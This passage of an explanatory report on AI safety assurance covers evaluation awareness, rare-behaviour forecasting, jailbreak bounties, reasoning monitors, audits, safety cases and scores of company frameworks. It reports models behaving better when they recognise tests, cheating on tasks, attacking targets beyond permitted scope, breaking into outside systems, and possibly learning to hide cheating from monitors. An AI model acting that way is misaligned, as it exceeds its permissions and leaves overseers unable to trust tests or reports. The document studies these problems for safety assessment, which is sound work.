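| GPT-6 Astra, Apollo's tests, maximum effort | Stated in written reasoning | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, simulated Codex tasks | Stated in written reasoning | 2.8% |
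| GPT-6 Astra, simulated Codex tasks | Stated in written reasoning | 9.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic's audit | Internal signals linked to a choice | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's audit | Internal signals linked to a choice | 43% |

The percentages from different methods are not comparable, but newer models score higher within each method. Results also depend heavily on the setting. Astra mentioned a test far less often in tasks based on real work than in Apollo's scenarios, but its rate in the real-work tasks was still higher than the 0.76% for models in the original traffic.

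Apollo found few cases of misbehaviour in its three days with the model, but because the model so often showed awareness of being tested, Apollo did not regard the low rates as substantial evidence either way. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and that it recognises half of them. Then only about 1,500 of 3,000 trials without misbehaviour provide any evidence about its behaviour in use, and the upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour rises from 0.1% to 0.2%. If it recognises every test, the trials set no limit. Assessors can't simply count the trials in which the model didn't recognise the test, because a model may recognise a test without writing that it has.

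A high rate of awareness does not show how much behaviour changes. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often awareness affected a choice but saying little about whether the choices became better or worse. Two recent experiments measured an effect, but in opposite directions.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task where it tended to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. The result also comes from a single task with an unusually blunt hint.

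The second was a study that OpenAI published in November 2026. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations in real Codex use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test runs, and their guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered most. They succeeded 61% of the time when they guessed correctly that it was about respecting warnings, compared with 23% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately.

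An assessor therefore cannot correct for test awareness by adding a fixed margin to the failure rate. She has to measure its effect for each test, by comparing runs with and without signs of a test or by comparing test results with real use. OpenAI did a version of this when it compared Astra with its predecessor on simulated tasks. After it excluded every case in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags. This makes awareness a less likely explanation for the improvement, though either model could have recognized a test without writing that down.

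In simulated cybersecurity tasks run by the UK's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted area in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access. The model often considered that the environment might be fake, and the institute does not yet know how far this influenced its actions. Even if it did, the attacks could still indicate a real risk. The institute notes that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

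### Forecasting what the test is too small to show

If a behaviour happens once in a hundred thousand requests, a test of 1,000 will almost certainly miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from the same 1,000 requests. A model's answers vary, so a request that gets a safe answer on the first attempt may get a dangerous one on the five-hundredth. They estimate each request's probability of getting a dangerous answer, which they call the elicitation probability, and study how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of requests grows.

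The forecast relies on a regularity in the most dangerous requests. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one request in n reaches. For large n, the negative logarithm of Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n increases tenfold. Here is an invented example:

| Requests, n | Q(n), the risk of the worst request expected among them | −ln Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 9.21 |
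| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.91 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 0.56% | 5.18 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 2.1% | 3.89 |

The first two rows come from the test. In the last column, the second value is three quarters of the first, so the tester multiplies by three quarters for each further row and converts the result back into a probability. If she had taken only one answer to each of the 1,000 requests, she would very probably have seen no failure. The forecast is that, among 100,000 requests, one will produce the behaviour about once in fifty attempts. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values instead of relying on two points.

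The researchers generated up to 100,000 requests for each behaviour and made forecasts from small subsets, so they could check their accuracy. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for safety, and across all settings their method underestimated the worst risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The method also worked for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or avoid being switched off, although the researchers warn that such answers may not match a model's actions in open-ended work.

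An error of a factor of ten is large when a policy has a limit of 0.2%, but such a forecast is still much better than taking a clean test to mean zero risk. The method's more serious weakness, which the simple formula shares, is its assumption that requests in use come from the same source as those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. Jones and colleagues also never forecast beyond a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular system receives billions of requests. They suggest continuing to forecast after release, when each day's real requests could correct the curve.

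### Paying people to get past a safeguard

Developers can estimate how often ordinary requests cause harm by testing a random sample of them. Because attackers adapt, developers also hire people or train models to attack the system, and let them learn from each failed attempt. These trials show what determined attackers can achieve with a given amount of effort.

Anthropic published one such trial in early 2025, for a prototype of the classifiers that check requests and answers. Over two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten forbidden questions. None found a method that worked for all ten. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests, so Anthropic revised it and in February invited the public to attack the new version for a week. Of the 339 people who took part, spending about 3,700 hours in total, four got through all eight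 levels, one with a single general method. Anthropic added this result to its original announcement.

The second outcome does not contradict the first. If each participant is treated as an independent trial, no success among 183 people is compatible with a success rate of up to 1.6% among similar people, and one success in 339 is a rate of 0.3%. This is only a rough check, because the two tests used different versions and questions, but it shows how little the first result ruled out. More importantly, one person who finds a general method can share it with everyone. For a safeguard against severe harm, the hours of skilled effort before the first success are therefore more informative than the share of participants who succeed.

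In OpenAI's tests against automated attackers that adapt over several turns, a model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. A high single-attempt score can fall quickly under this rule. For example, OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of attacks that placed malicious instructions in outside text. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 100 attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, so a persistent attacker could do better or worse.

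An adversarial trial can't measure how common a problem is. РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges its auditing agents' results depend on the agents' access and resources, and do not show how often the problems occur in real use. Similarly, the value of a trial in which no attack succeeds depends on the attackers' skill. To compare two such trials, assessors need to know who attacked, for how long and with what help.

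### Does written reasoning count as evidence?

If a model writes down an intention to break a rule, that is strong evidence of a problem, even if the attempt fails. A record with nothing suspicious in it is harder to interpret.

The value of a clean record depends on how often a model's reasoning reveals its misbehaviour. Suppose a model secretly does something forbidden in one run out of a hundred, and a monitor reading its reasoning catches 80% of these runs and raises no false alarms. About 0.2% of the runs that pass then contain the forbidden action. If the monitor catches only half, the figure is 0.5%. A clean record is evidence in both cases, but much weaker evidence in the second.

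Developers can estimate this detection rate by testing a monitor on runs where they already know what the model did. The companies' reports suggest that the rate varies between models. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning reflected its later behaviour well. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that such monitoring misses reasoning that never appears in the text, and that many of the evaluators were models from the same family, which may share its assumptions. The paper argues that some of the conclusions are more confident than the methods justify, but does not claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. Anthropic reported that a later model, Claude Mythos 5, did not always put its awareness of a test into words.

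OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that it is harder for people and programs to detect misbehaviour from what the model writes and does. OpenAI released it anyway because other tests indicated that it was more likely than its predecessor to respect safety restrictions. That reasoning is coherent, but it relies more heavily on those other tests, some of which are affected by evaluation awareness. OpenAI also measures this awareness mainly through the model's written reasoning, so lower monitorability makes those measurements less certain too.

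In 2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, can still include it. But the developer should state the detection rate, measure it again for every new version, and say what other evidence would support the claim if the rate fell. OpenAI has said that it will not accept a further decline beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends to new situations. It has not published the limit, so outsiders cannot yet tell what result would cross it.

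## What does procedural assurance show, and when is it only paperwork?

A test result can support a safety claim only if the testers followed the method they describe and tested the version that customers use. Outsiders seldom watch the tests, so they depend on the company's records and on auditors who check those records.

### What an auditor examines

Suppose an auditor named Lindqvist visits Larch's developer to find out whether it follows its own policy. The policy requires the head of security to sign every release decision and excludes the product team, so he first asks who sets her bonus and who signs when she is on holiday. He then picks thirty changes at random from the log and asks for the test report that each one required. He compares the date of each report with the date of the release, because a report written after the release can't have influenced it. He also reads the minutes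 of the managers' review meetings, looking for a decision that a test result changed. If the managers have discussed forty reports and never altered anything, they may be approving whatever reaches them.

One of the thirty changes has no test report, because an engineer logged new instructions for Larch as a spelling correction. Lindqvist records a nonconformity, an auditor's term for a failure to meet a requirement. The company must now run the missing test, find out why the failure happened, look for similar cases and show that its remedy works. It finds four more mislabelled changes, and from then on a second engineer must agree before a change is logged as a spelling correction.

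Testing Larch would not have revealed this fault. But even if all thirty reports had been in place, up to about one in ten of all changes could have lacked a report, by the same arithmetic as for clean tests. Lindqvist also never runs Larch. If he passes the company, he confirms that its staff followed the policy in the cases he sampled, but the policy itself may still be bad.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

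The best-known standard for audits of this kind is ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023. It covers a company's management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it runs its AI work. The company must set a policy, assess risks and effects on people, decide how to address both, keep records, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls on topics such as data quality and information for users, and a company may omit a control if it gives a reason. A certification firm first reads the company's documents and then checks whether the company does what they describe. Its certificate lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

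Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained ISO 42001 certification. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes the company's approach as "informed by" ISO 42001 and other standards. This is a weaker claim because it sets no requirement that an auditor could find the company had failed to meet.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 and added a supplement on generative AI in July 2024. Companies use it voluntarily, and NIST issues no certificates. The framework divides the work into four functions: "govern" (roles and policies), "map" (the setting and its risks), "measure" (the tests) and "manage" (the response). It does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation,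 diversity and climate change.

A company could therefore conform to both documents while its model remained dangerous. Suppose Larch's developer has a written test method that allows only one attempt and no tools, so Larch gets into two practice networks instead of nine. The testers record a low risk, a manager signs, a committee reviews the result and an internal auditor confirms that everyone followed the method. The file understates the danger even though every entry in it is true. The company could also run the better test and accept the result because its own criteria allow it.

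An expert auditor might prevent the first of these failures. ISO/IEC 42001 requires measurement methods that give valid results, so Lindqvist could record a nonconformity if he knew how much elicitation matters. If he knew only about management systems, he would probably pass the company. Neither kind of expertise would help with timing, because management systems improve after people notice a fault and correct its cause. This suits small, frequent errors, but a company that improved its procedures after a gang had shut down a country's hospitals would still conform to the standard.

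*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five AI companies' safety frameworks with international standards for risk management. These standards are narrower than ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's processes as a whole. The study found that the frameworks and the standards each had something the other lacked. The frameworks contain capability thresholds and, in some cases, stress tests by outsiders, which are rare in the standards. The standards require a company to justify its thresholds in terms of likelihood and severity, to give the responsible staff enough resources, and to keep checking whether the whole system works. Most of the frameworks were vague about resources or didn't mention them. This matters to an auditor because a small safety team may have the right titles but no time to read the reports it signs.

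The standards also change slowly. ISO reviews its documents about every five years, and the current text of ISO/IEC 42001 is older than the first commercial reasoning systems. The AI Security Institute hopes that the practices it is developing with companies will inform formal technical standards, but it does not seek to make them compulsory.

### The dispute over aircraft software

Engineers were arguing about the value of prescribed procedures long before anyone applied them to AI. In civil aviation the main document is DO-178C, published in 2011 by the American standards organisation RTCA. Regulators accept it as a way to get software approved. The number of objectives a developer must meet depends on what would happen if the software failed. Software whose failure could crash the aircraft belongs to Level A and has 71 objectives, which concern its plans, requirements, reviews, tests and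 version control. For 30 of them, someone other than the author has to do the checking. Software at Level D, whose failure would have only minor effects, has 26 objectives. The developer does not have to demonstrate a failure rate for the software at any level.

One exacting Level A objective requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, a rule like one on the Airbus A320 opens the spoilers, panels that destroy the wings' lift after landing, if there is weight on both main landing gear legs or if the wheels are spinning fast. Three tests are enough for this rule. The spoilers must stay shut when neither condition is true, and they must open when either one alone is true. If a programmer had written "and" instead of "or", the last two tests would fail.

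In September 1993 an A320 landed at Warsaw in rain, with a stronger tailwind than the crew expected. Its software allowed the spoilers to open only if there was weight on both main landing gear legs or the wheels were spinning. One leg touched down well before the other, and the wheels slid over the water without spinning up, so the spoilers stayed shut for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The investigators mainly faulted the crew's decisions, but the software had done exactly what its specification required. Tests against that specification could not expose its assumption that an aircraft on the ground always meets at least one of those two conditions.

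*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a report by a US National Research Council committee under the computer scientist Daniel Jackson, proposed a different approach. Developers would state explicitly which properties the software has and what they assume about its surroundings, then present evidence for that claim. They could choose their own methods as long as the evidence was convincing. For the spoilers, the claim might be "they open within one second of touchdown on any permitted runway, in any permitted wind". The developer would have had to defend the assumption about weight and wheels to people who knew about wet runways.

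The committee objected to indirect evidence. Knowing that careful engineers performed the prescribed activities is a reason to expect good software, but it does not show that a particular program has a particular property. The committee still held that developers need disciplined procedures to keep their evidence connected to the software, and it acknowledged that much of the benefit of aviation's rules may come indirectly, from fostering a culture of care. DO-178C, published four years later, left the objectives of the version the committee had examined largely unchanged, though a supplement now lets developers replace some tests with formal proofs.

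### Errors that no final test finds

Aviation's rules are strict partly because nobody can test long enough to observe a failure that should happen once in a billion hours, so inspectors have to examine how the developer worked. Testing the finished product can also miss some errors. DO-178C requires developers to trace each piece of Level A code back to a requirement. A reviewer who does this will find a leftover maintenance routine that no requirement mentions, while testers who derive their tests from the requirements have no reason to run it.

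Training can leave similar faults in a language model. Suppose a program scoring Larch's answers during training could also read its chain of thought, and lowered the score whenever Larch wrote about cheating. Larch might learn to cheat without writing about it. Every later test that relied on its written reasoning would then give a better result, and the testers couldn't tell why. With a record of what each scoring program could read, they would find the mistake in minutes.

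A record is just as useful if details of the practice networks have leaked into Larch's training data, because a reviewer could find the leak in the list of training documents but not from the test score.

### Two studies of surgical checklists

Surgeons have studied on a large scale whether prescribed steps improve results. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. The items include confirming the patient's identity and counting the sponges.

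*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser, Berry and colleagues, 2009) followed 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced and 3,955 afterwards, at eight hospitals in eight countries. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan, Saskin and colleagues, 2014) examined province-wide adoption, using health records from 101 hospitals for the three months before and after each one adopted a checklist.

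| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |
| How researchers found complications | Trained staff followed each patient | Administrative records |

Neither of the small changes in Ontario was statistically significant. The Ontario figures are compatible with a fall of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving reported in 2009, so chance alone doesn't explain the gap between the studies.

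Lucian Leape, a physician who commented on the Ontario study when it appeared, thought the hospitals had probably not really used the checklist. The province made them publish how often they used it, and they reported very high rates. Such reports can be unreliable. In a study by Levy and colleagues (2012), observers watched 142 operations at an American children's hospital. The hospital's records showed that the checks due before the first cut had been completed in all 142, but no team had carried out every item.

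The hospitals also introduced the checklist differently. In 2009 a local team at each site trained the staff and worked with the researchers, but Ontario had no standard training. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate was already lower than the eight hospitals' rate with the checklist. At the four hospitals in richer countries in 2009, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a drop that could have been due to chance.

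The 2009 study may also have exaggerated the benefit. Neither study had a comparison group of hospitals that did not adopt the checklist, so some other improvement could have lowered the rates, and staff may have taken more care because researchers were watching. A trial in Norway by Haugen and colleagues (2015) accounted for other improvements by introducing the checklist in different surgical departments in a random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, but the fall in deaths was not statistically significant.

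Together, the studies suggest that checks can prevent some harm when a team actually carries them out, but that ordering hospitals to use a form achieves much less. An auditor of an AI company therefore has reason to watch the staff run a test instead of only reading the report, because a form filled in after the event looks the same as an honest one.

### A small safety case

A safety case is a written argument that sets out the explicit claim and evidence Jackson's committee asked for. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety-critical industries have long used such cases. In 2024, Anthropic sketched some for future models. It considered a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety probably infeasible, but still wanted an argument that others could check, ideally one that concluded with a limit on the probability of catastrophe. It expected a full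 case to run to hundreds of pages.

A much smaller one will do for the law firm whose agent reads its inbox and sends mail. The partners want to support this claim:

> From January to June, at most one in 1,000 of the agent's messages will give confidential information to someone who isn't allowed to have it.

The partners first have to decide what the claim covers. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety engineers draw a boundary around the system and specify the conditions in which it will operate. If the firm leaves the address list outside the boundary, nobody will be responsible for errors in it. If the firm includes the model supplier's data centre, it takes on risks it cannot control. The partners include the agent, the address check and the list, and assume that the supplier keeps its machines secure.

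The main claim follows if four supporting claims are true: every message goes to someone on the approved list, the list is correct, messages to people on the list seldom reveal too much, and the evidence for the first three claims concerns the system that is running.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can write only to addresses on the list | Proof about the address check | The agent can reach people in another way |
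| The list contains only staff and current clients | Signed record of a weekly review | The reviewer signs without reading |
| At most one in 1,000 messages to people on the list reveals too much | 3,000 test messages with no leak | Real messages differ from the test messages |
| The firm proved and tested the system now in use | Log of all changes | The supplier updates the model without telling the firm |

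A proof supports the first claim, a test supports the third, and process records support the other two. The records matter to the whole argument because a proof about an old version of the check would be worthless.

The useful work begins with the last column. A junior lawyer notices that the agent can create calendar entries and the calendar program emails an invitation, with notes, to anyone the agent names. The proof is still correct, but its first supporting claim is false. The firm also sends invitations through the address check and updates the proof. A partner adds a former client to the list to test whether the weekly reviewer reads it, and the reviewer removes him two days later. The firm also gets the supplier to keep the model version fixed, and has the software record the version with every message.

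One doubt remains, since the test messages came from the firm's contract work and in March the firm will start handling divorces. Both spouses may be on the list, because the firm already works for the husband's company. Nobody has tested whether the agent would keep the wife's plans from him, so the partners exclude divorces from the claim and block the agent from those files. If no doubt ever changes the claim in a safety case, probably nobody has read it seriously.

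The argument fails if any of its four parts fails, so the remaining doubts add up. Suppose an outside assessor puts the chance that each supporting claim is false at 1%, 2%, 5% and 2%. The chance that the argument fails is then at most the sum, 10%, whether or not the four doubts are connected. Those percentages are her judgements, and another assessor may choose different ones, but the two can see which part they disagree about. The partners must also decide whether the result is good enough. If the agent sends 24,000 messages in six months, the claim would allow 24 leaks, and evidence can't settle whether their clients should accept that.

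Long doubts that the method carries over to highly capable AI, because anyone who tries to apply it soon meets unsolved scientific problems. His account of ordinary safety engineering shows two of the difficulties. Engineers usually argue that a system is safe under the conditions they designed it for, whereas people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. Engineers also concentrate on intended use, while AI companies' frameworks are largely about criminals and other attackers.

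### How the Nimrod's safety case became paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the Nimrod to find dangers such as this one.

*The Nimrod Review* (2009), written for the government by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that escaping fuel had most probably touched a very hot air duct. This danger had existed for decades because of the aircraft's original design and later modifications. In his view, a careful safety case would have revealed it, but the people responsible had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe and had treated the safety case as a matter of documenting this.

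Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that it had finished the task. The safety case rated the fire hazard in the relevant part of the aircraft as tolerable. QinetiQ, which the ministry paid for independent advice, supported the approval without having read the reports properly. An auditor who looked only for meetings, signatures and a large file would have found them.

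His general complaints about safety cases included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing to people who do not operate the equipment, and audits that look only at the process. He recommended short documents written by the operators themselves, and suggested calling them "risk cases". The new name matters because someone told to show that an aircraft is safe can stop after collecting enough favourable evidence, without explaining what happens to fuel that escapes near a hot pipe. Describing the aircraft's risks requires that explanation.

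The same could have happened at the law firm. If the partners had already announced the agent to clients, they might have recorded the calendar problem as "open", promised to look at it later, and signed, and the table would have looked almost the same.

### OpenAI's proposal for frontier training

Two months after its model broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026). The paper argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour.

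The technical guidelines cover the model's behaviour, its containment and its monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should check their training data automatically and by hand, and penalise models that exploit a flaw in a test. Automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, and a final test of Larch would have missed the mistake of showing it to them. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes with partly trained models, keep records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them, and run a live monitor that alerts a person on duty and pauses the run.

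The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlines the organisational half of the list. Before the run, staff write down their dissents in a "pre-mortem" that imagines how it could go wrong. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist must all approve the run. The list also covers audits, pausing a run or returning to an earlier version, a full account of residual risk, and the investigation and public disclosure of incidents.

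Several of these are easy to check. Anyone with access can see whether three named people signed before a run continued, whether a grader could read the chain of thought, and whether the storage system allows edits. A promise to invest "heavily" in sandboxes is harder to check because it is unclear what would break it. The list also doesn't specify how convincing the evidence must be before the three people, who all work for the company, sign.

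The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside the company or by customers, and the framework that would turn them into rules was still unwritten. thezvi considers the list far better than existing practice, but doubts that following all of it would make a sufficient safety case for a very advanced system. He would also let the board and ordinary technical staff veto a run, and he wants escape attempts to count as incidents even if a safeguard stops them or the model abandons them. A log of only successful escapes may stay empty while a model keeps trying.

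In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the way they were dismissed had made former colleagues afraid to speak and work as openly as before. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. But the answer bears directly on the guidelines, because an empty page for dissents can mean either that everyone agrees or that nobody dares to write.

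By 18 November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced. It now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers, which closes part of the gap in the September text. The wording on oversight is looser, because the company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions.

Two days earlier, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside assessors, whose first studies are to complement its safety cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will look for signs that a model might work against its developers, and thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces the four claims it will assess:

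- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring it out.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

This has the structure of a real safety case, but its claims are less independent than they appear. The middle two rest on people having seen no subversion, which is good evidence only if they would have noticed it. If the last claim failed, those two would be much weaker. Training records are a different kind of evidence, because they can show what the company rewarded without anyone having to detect subversion. A sound assessment of the first claim would therefore be especially valuable, although a model can also learn habits that nobody meant to reward.

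Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against requiring companies to convince outside auditors of a model's safety case before deploying it. He says nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and he thinks companies would probably continue much as before, but with the auditors' approval. He also objects that checks on deployment come too late for some dangers, such as the theft of a company's research.

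The Nimrod example supports Westover's fear that safety cases become a rubber stamp. But his argument is about using them to restrain the whole industry, and it leaves them some value as a way to find faults. The law firm learned about its calendar because someone had to list the ways a proof could be irrelevant. Failure to produce a convincing case also doesn't have to end in approval. If a company had committed beforehand to stop whenever the case was unconvincing, not knowing whether the system was safe would count against releasing it. But the people judging whether the case was convincing would then be under all the pressure Westover describes.

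OpenAI's leaders went further in the direction he opposes. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose common standards requiring every company to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models pass a set level of capability. The criteria for the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Altman and Brockman would base the levels largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, together with other tests. OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is difficult to compare between laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning. The company has published its models' scores, but they come from its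 internal code, and outsiders cannot verify them.

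## How have outside reviewers scored the companies' frameworks?

The assessors who signed agreements with OpenAI in November 2026 will study its training and internal use of models. Most outside reviewers lack such access and have to judge a company by what it publishes. They can score the text of its framework or look for published evidence that the company does what it promised.

### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

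In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026) scored the frameworks of twelve companies that had promised at the Seoul summit to publish one. They did the work at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management. They scored each company on 65 criteria drawn from the framework by Campos and colleagues that links thresholds to a risk tolerance. Campos is an author of both works. They published their reasons for each score, with quotations and a suggested improvement.

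The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers how a company finds dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements trigger which protections. Risk treatment covers the protections and later checks on them. Risk governance covers who decides, who can object and who audits.

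The only possible scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A company gets 10% if it barely mentions the subject, 50% if it gives decent information with important gaps, and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard. It scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider". One researcher gave the first scores in three dimensions, a second scored governance, and two more reviewed everything for consistency. The reviewers read only the frameworks, because a system card may describe something the company did once, whereas a framework commits the company to keep doing it.

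### One criterion, from quotation to total

Under criterion 2.1.1.1, reviewers check whether a framework sets out a risk tolerance for every kind of risk, at least in words. The company may express the tolerance as a number of deaths, a sum of money or a scenario.

Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework 75%. It lists "catastrophic outcomes we must strive to prevent" for each kind of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI's framework specifies more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. This is more exact than Meta's list, but xAI got 50% because it sets no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10%. Its framework refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining either part of the phrase.

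The criterion carries about 2.3% of the total score. It is worth a third of the marks for defining a tolerance, which make up 80% of the part on setting a tolerance, which is 35% of risk analysis and evaluation, which is a quarter of the total. Meta's 75% on the criterion therefore accounts for 1.75 points of its overall score of 21%. A stricter reader might object that Meta names outcomes to prevent but never says how much risk of them it would accept, and give it 25%. Meta's total would then fall by about 1.2 points, enough to remove its lead over Google DeepMind.

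### The results

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
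| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Best of every company combined | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

The totals are low partly because Stelling and colleagues hold a few years of AI practice to the standards of industries that have managed risk for decades. But companies could score higher using provisions that already exist. As the last row shows, a company that adopted the best provision from any framework on each criterion would score 51%, nearly three times the median.

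The gap between the combined best score and the median is widest in governance, where they are 75% and 20%. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so AI companies could adopt them now. In risk analysis the combined best is only 28%, perhaps because nobody has yet developed good methods for the companies to copy.

The 51% does not prove that one company could keep all those promises at once. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five leaders in model capabilities (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI). The study suggests that the leading developers could learn from the others, but also that ambitious promises may be easier to make for a company under less pressure to carry them out.

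### Missing numbers and missing auditors

No company stated its risk tolerance as a severity combined with a probability. OpenAI defines severe harm in deaths and dollars, but doesn't say what probability of that harm it would consider too high. The required strength of Larch's filter, 99.8%, followed from a tolerance of one successful attack in a hundred years. Nobody can do that calculation without a tolerance. No company scored above 10% for putting a measurable limit on its safeguards against misuse.

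Companies used discretionary wording most often for the decisions that would hurt them most, such as pausing development, where they tend to write that they "may consider" it or will act "as appropriate". xAI, for example, "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", which leaves xAI to decide both what is unjustifiable and what to do about it. Stelling and colleagues accept that this flexibility can help a company learn while the science is immature, but they object that outsiders cannot then predict what the company will do or show that it broke its word.

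Seven of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, scored zero for internal audit, which means a check on risk management by employees who are independent of the people running it. More companies promised outside audits, though Anthropic's promise covers only procedure. All twelve scored zero on whether they promise to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference. A company could therefore hire an excellent assessor, suppress an unwelcome report and still comply with its framework.

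### Promises that became weaker

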